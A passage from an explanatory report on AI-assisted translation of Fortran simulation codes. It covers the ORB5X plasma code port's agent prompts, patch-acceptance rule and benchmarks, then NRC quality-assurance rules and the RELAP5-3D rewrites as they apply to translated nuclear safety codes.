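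Collisions between particles are harder to match because ORB5 simulates them with random kicks to the markers' velocities. To produce identical results, both programs must draw the same random numbers and give each one to the same marker. But a marker's place in memory changes during a run, because when markers cross into a part of the doughnut that another process handles, the program sends them to that process and fills the gaps with markers from the end of its list. The team wrote unit tests for the random-number generators and the collision routines, but does not mention collisions in describing the three full benchmarks.

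Rounding can cause differences even when all the markers match, because each grid value is a sum over many markers and a GPU may add them in a different order. Simulations with magnetic fluctuations are especially sensitive, because one large term in the equation for the magnetic field nearly cancels most of the markers' current. The physics depends on the small remainder, where a rounding difference can matter much more, as in the CReSS subtraction.

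### Instructions for the agents

The team used several agent programs, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, partly with open-weight models that ran on its own cluster. The paper prints a typical prompt. It tells the agent that the goal is numerical agreement with ORB5, not a redesign, and sets rules such as these:

- Keep the lower and upper limits of every Fortran array, and mark each index shift with a comment.
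- Keep the precision of every number, using the project's own type names.
- Identify sums whose order affects the result.
- Keep every error check, even one that looks redundant.
- Do not simplify formulas, reorder arithmetic or merge loops, except as an openly proposed optimisation.

The rule about array limits requires more than subtracting 1 from every index. Many ORB5 arrays include guard cells, which are copies of neighbouring data like the halo in FESOM2, and their indices may run from −2 to N + 2. Element 0 of such an array is the third in memory, so a C++ program has to add 2 to the index. An agent that subtracted 1 instead would read memory outside the array. The paper identifies indexing as the most common problem and warns that a direct rewrite can compile and still be wrong by one cell.

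### When to keep a patch

ORB5 writes its results in HDF5, a file format that stores named arrays called datasets. After each patch, the agent had to build the port and run it, along with the Fortran code when practical, on the same input. It then compared the two output files dataset by dataset. For selected datasets it computed a norm, a single number summarising the size of the differences.

The team kept a patch only if the number of discrepancies or the measured error fell, or if they stayed the same and the patch made the next translation step possible. Suppose 12 datasets differ from the Fortran results. A corrected loop limit reduces this to 9, so the team keeps the patch. The next patch leaves the count at 9 but adds a communication routine that later work needs, so the team keeps it too. A third patch raises the count to 11, and the agent has to explain why and then revise or withdraw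 it.

This rule prevents an agent from arguing that its code looks right, but it can reject a correct repair, because when two errors partly cancel, fixing one of them makes the comparison worse. The team that translated the STAR genomics program ran into this problem and solved it by tracing single reads through both programs. The ORB5X rule also requires a statement of the suspected cause, which gives the agent or a reviewer a chance to notice the cancelling errors.

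The second weakness is the clause about unchanged results. A patch that the benchmark never runs leaves every dataset unchanged, so the comparison cannot reject it. For example, the ORB5X team translated ORB5's option for fast-rotating plasmas but has not yet run a rotating-plasma benchmark, and it writes that a claim of production-level support should wait for one.

The team tested in four settings of increasing difficulty. A run with one CPU process exposes errors in indices, loop limits and the order of arithmetic. A run with several processes can expose errors in exchanging guard cells or moving markers. A GPU run exposes missing copies between CPU and GPU memory, and threads that interfere with each other. The last setting uses several GPUs.

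When a new discrepancy appeared, the agent received the list of changed datasets, their norms, the number of processes, the type of hardware and the recent patch. It then had to propose one small hypothesis and either a minimal patch or a diagnostic. A developer reviewed the patches and chose what to keep.

The port also has unit tests for single routines. Some contain formulas and special cases taken from the Fortran source, so an agent that misread a formula could put the same mistake into both the code and the test. The comparison of complete output files is better evidence.

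### Three benchmarks

| | ITG | ITPA | Chirping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Turbulence driven by differences in ion temperature | A magnetic wave driven by fast ions | A wave whose frequency shifts as it exchanges energy with fast ions |
| Markers | 256 million | 150 million | 240 million |
| Grid | 256 × 512 × 256 | 256 × 256 × 64 | 200 × 128 × 64 |
| Length, in gyrations of an ion | about 1,270 | about 11,900 | about 1,090 |
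| Fields compared | Electric potential | Electric potential and both parts of the magnetic potential | Electric potential and both parts of the magnetic potential |

The last two benchmarks test the magnetic calculation, which the first, the ITG case, cannot test because it has no magnetic fluctuations. ORB5 splits the magnetic potential into two parts and, at the end of each time step, moves everything into one part and adjusts the markers to match. The team warns that a small change in the order of these operations can disturb the magnetic fields while the electric results still agree. A port with this error could therefore pass the ITG case.

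The paper's abstract reports agreement of "almost machine accuracy" in all three cases, which means differences close to the rounding error of a single operation. In the detailed results, the paper claims machine accuracy for ITPA and Chirping, but for ITG it calls the two outputs consistent and shows a map of the error at the end of the run. It presents the errors in charts and gives no numbers for them in the text.

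Close agreement in the ITPA case is plausible even after so many gyrations because the filter keeps only four wave patterns, which limits how much chaos can magnify rounding differences. Turbulence is chaotic, however, and the paper doesn't discuss how fast the two ITG runs diverge or whether they would still match in a much longer simulation.

The paper also does not report which test caught which error or how many errors the agents made, so readers cannot tell how often to expect errors in a similar port. It does name the recurring types, which readers could check for in such a port. Besides indexing, these were loop limits, the memory order of arrays, and the order of sums.

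ORB5 can also be checked without a reference code. Without heating or other sources, any energy the markers lose must appear in the fields. The program calculates the loss from the markers and the gain from the grid, so an error in the exchange between them should upset the balance. The team considers such balances stronger tests than checks of single kernels, but it reports none for the port.

### What a change to a fission safety code sets off

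Anyone can publish a result from ORB5X, but the operator of a fission plant in the United States must show the NRC how the plant would behave in an accident, and the law regulates the quality of the simulation codes it uses to do so.

The foundation of the rules for fission safety codes is Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. The appendix defines quality assurance as the planned and systematic actions needed for adequate confidence that a structure, system or component will work in service. It covers design, testing and modification as well as construction. Its third criterion, on design control, applies to accident analyses, among other things. It requires that people other than the original designers check the work, and that design changes go through controls commensurate with those for the original design.

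These rules have applied to software for decades. *Handbook of Software Quality Assurance Techniques Applicable to the Nuclear Industry* (Bryant and Wilburn, 1987) recommended ways to apply Appendix B to programs for designing and operating plants. The requirement for an independent check is especially relevant to translated code, because in several of the projects above one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it. The regulation's wording is "individuals or groups", and its drafters had people in mind, so an owner would be unwise to rely on a second agent alone. The GAMESS team's rule that two people approve each change fits the requirement better.

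The NRC gives more specific guidance on evaluation models, its term for the codes used to analyse a particular accident together with their inputs, assumptions and procedures. Its *Regulatory Guide* (2006) notice announced Regulatory Guide 1.203, which describes how developers should build and assess these models. Models the NRC had already approved remained acceptable, but the NRC should review any unapproved model an applicant wants to use.

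The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a companion document for the agency's reviewers, calls for comparisons with experiments that isolate one physical effect and with experiments that reproduce the interaction of many. The developer must run all these comparisons with the frozen version of the model that it submits. It must justify results from any other version case by case, because "even “small” changes to the evaluation model can have unintended consequences".

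By this standard, a translation is a different version. Its owner could rerun all the comparisons with the new code, which takes mostly computer time and analysts' work if the input files still exist. Or the owner could use differential tests to argue that the old results still hold. That argument would be strongest for an exact port like the GAMESS files. It would be harder to make for a GPU port that agrees within a tolerance, because someone would have to show that no threshold in the code turns a small difference into a large one.

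Several other points in the review plan are stricter than the tests in most of the published translation projects:

- The comparisons must cover the entire range of conditions in the accident, with the same code options as the plant calculation. The FESOM2 port's long runs used one configuration and weather from past decades.
- They must include all the important measured variables, so that a good match in one does not come from errors that cancel. The final test of the CReSS port compared only two pressure extremes.
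- A qualified engineer must be able to understand the documentation without asking the person who wrote the code. For a translation by an agent, nobody may be available to ask, so the records have to explain each choice.

When an approved model changes, NRC reviewers can limit their review to the new material if nothing in it invalidates the earlier approval. Otherwise they must review the entire model. This distinction is hard to apply to a translated code, because translation replaces every line without changing the physics.

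While the NRC was drafting Regulatory Guide 1.203, companies raised a similar concern, asking whether small changes to approved methods would have to go through the whole process. According to a 2002 letter from an NRC advisory committee, the staff responded by adding a graded approach, which sets out how far a developer may shorten the process for a given application. The owner of a translated code would presumably ask for a shortened review and would have to persuade the NRC that replacing every line is a small change.

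### Fifty degrees

For emergency cooling, Section 50.46 of the regulations requires plant owners to estimate how any change or error in the evaluation model affects the calculated peak temperature of the fuel cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. They must report changes to the NRC at least once a year. A change is significant if it moves the peak by more than 50 °F (28 °C) from the result of the last acceptable model, and owners must report it within 30 days.

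The rule adds up the absolute sizes of small changes. If one correction raises the peak by 30 °F and a later one lowers it by 25 °F, the net effect is 5 °F, but the sum is 55 °F and the owner has to report a significant change. This prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling each other out.

The 50 °F limit is a threshold for reporting and would be a poor test of a translation, because a faithful translation should shift the peak temperature by far less. A wrong constant that moved the peak by 10 °F in the accident under study would stay below the limit but could have a much larger effect in another accident. The tests against the original code need a much tighter tolerance.

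### The software part of NQA-1

NQA-1 is a quality standard from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, that nuclear companies use to apply requirements like those of Appendix B. A 2003 letter in the files of the DNFSB, the board that oversees safety at US defence nuclear sites, lists the parts of the 2000 edition that deal with software: a section on design control, a subpart on computer software for nuclear facilities and a non-mandatory guide. They cover design, reviews, testing, documentation, purchasing, reporting and correcting problems, and configuration management, which means tracking exactly which version of a program is in use.

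For a translated code, the handling of errors could be the most expensive of these. Auditors using a checklist from EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, check whether a supplier assesses the impact of software errors on "past and present use of active and retired software". Translation sometimes exposes faults in the original. ForTress, for instance, found that two of its Fortran programs read uninitialised memory. The developers of a research code would add such a fault to a list of known issues, but the owner of a safety code would have to find out which past analyses it affected, even if the Fortran was no longer in use.

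The purchasing rules also raise a question about commercial language models, because a company that uses one cannot inspect how it works, and the vendor may replace it a few months later. The easiest answer is to treat the model's output like a draft from an unknown programmer and rely entirely on reviewing and testing the code. This works only if the tests are good enough on their own.

### RELAP5-3D and its many Fortrans

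Owners have rewritten reactor codes before, without AI. RELAP5-3D, which Idaho National Laboratory (INL) develops, simulates the flow of water and steam through a nuclear plant. Engineers around the world use it for safety analysis, design and operator training, according to *Reformulation RELAP5-3D in Fortran 95 and Results* (Mesina, 2010). For the Fortran 95 version, the developers completely reworked its database and converted the source code to use newer Fortran features.

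It was one of several such moves. Mesina (2021), in *RELAP5 3D Architectural Upgrades through Gnu Fortran Adaptation*, traces the code from Fortran 66 to Fortran 77 after compilers settled in the mid-1980s, to Fortran 90 in the early 2000s and to Fortran 95 in 2010. In 2019 the developers adapted it to the free GNU compiler, which required converting it to Fortran 2003. Mesina says the updates were needed because programs that do not keep up with the computer industry stop working.

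RELAP5-3D has more than 300,000 lines (Mesina, Aumiller and Buschman, 2014, *Automated, highly accurate verification of relAP5-3D*), so checking every version from scratch would be a huge task. INL instead uses sequential verification, which it describes as checking the code against its specifications when programmers first write it and relying on regression tests afterwards. A regression test compares a new version with the previous one to detect unintended changes. This is the same idea as differential testing, with the previous version as the reference code.

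In Mesina, Aumiller and Buschman (2015), in *Extremely accurate sequential verification of RELAP5-3D*, the team describes an automated and highly accurate form of this comparison. It also tests four capabilities that an ordinary run might not exercise:

- Repeating a time step. A reactor code may find that a step was too long, discard the result and try again. If it fails to restore even one variable to its old value, the second attempt starts from a mixture of old and new data.
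- Continuing from a restart file. A run that stops and resumes should match one that never stopped.
- Several cases in one run. Data left over from the first case could spoil the second.
- Running with or without a link to another program.

These tests would suit AI translations. Languages differ in how long variables keep their values, and a translation that resets a variable too early, or never resets it, could still pass a test that runs a single case without interruption. Three of the four tests don't need the old program, because a tester can compare the new program with itself, for example by running a case alone and then as the second of two.

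An exact comparison has another advantage when a code goes through many versions. If version 2 matches version 1 exactly on a set of tests and version 3 matches version 2, then version 3 also matches version 1 on those tests. This doesn't hold with a tolerance, because small differences can add up. If the tolerance is 0.1% and each version is compared only with the previous one, twenty successive changes could all pass and still leave the code about 2% away from the original. A team that uses a tolerance should therefore also compare each version with the original.

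The chain breaks whenever developers deliberately change the physics, because the results should then differ. The usual remedy is to check the new physics against its specification and restart the chain from there. This break is also a good reason to keep translation separate from improvements, as the FESOM2 and GAMESS teams did.

RELAP5-3D is a precedent for rewriting a safety code in stages and testing each version against the last. It is a weaker precedent for AI translation, because its developers did the rewriting themselves over about forty years and stayed within Fortran. The papers on the automated method appeared four and five years after the Fortran 95 version, so they are not evidence of how well the team checked that conversion.

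### The public record on AI and fission codes

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published AI translation of a fission safety code and no NRC statement on AI-generated code in such programs. Companies and laboratories may be translating such codes privately. The situation is similar for weapons codes, except that a safety code for a commercial plant would eventually have to go before a regulator.

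NJOY2016 comes closest to a fission safety code, but it doesn't simulate accidents, and the ForTress benchmark ran only about 4% of its lines. The exact match on those lines is encouraging for a wider attempt.

Laboratories are also writing new codes, which may reduce the demand for translation. NEAMS's *Code Descriptions*, from a US programme for advanced reactor simulation, lists several that build on MOOSE, a shared framework with a regression-test system and NQA-1-compliant processes. A new code avoids the old Fortran, but its developers have to validate it against experiments from the beginning.

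On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 reforms to reactor licensing and oversight, which Power Magazine describes as the agency's most visible response so far to a 2025 presidential order to overhaul its regulations. According to the NRC, licensees could choose a new, internationally aligned quality-assurance standard. They could also use risk-informed alternatives to the traditional requirements for safety analyses and model updates, in which the effort depends on how likely and how serious a failure would be. This might shorten the route to approval for a translated code whose errors could do little harm.

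The package was evidently still pending in late October. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that the first major change the NRC completed under the order was a different rule, which lets applicants use test data and analyses from the Energy and War Departments' reactor demonstration programmes. Such data could eventually give the owners of new and translated codes more experiments to compare those codes with.
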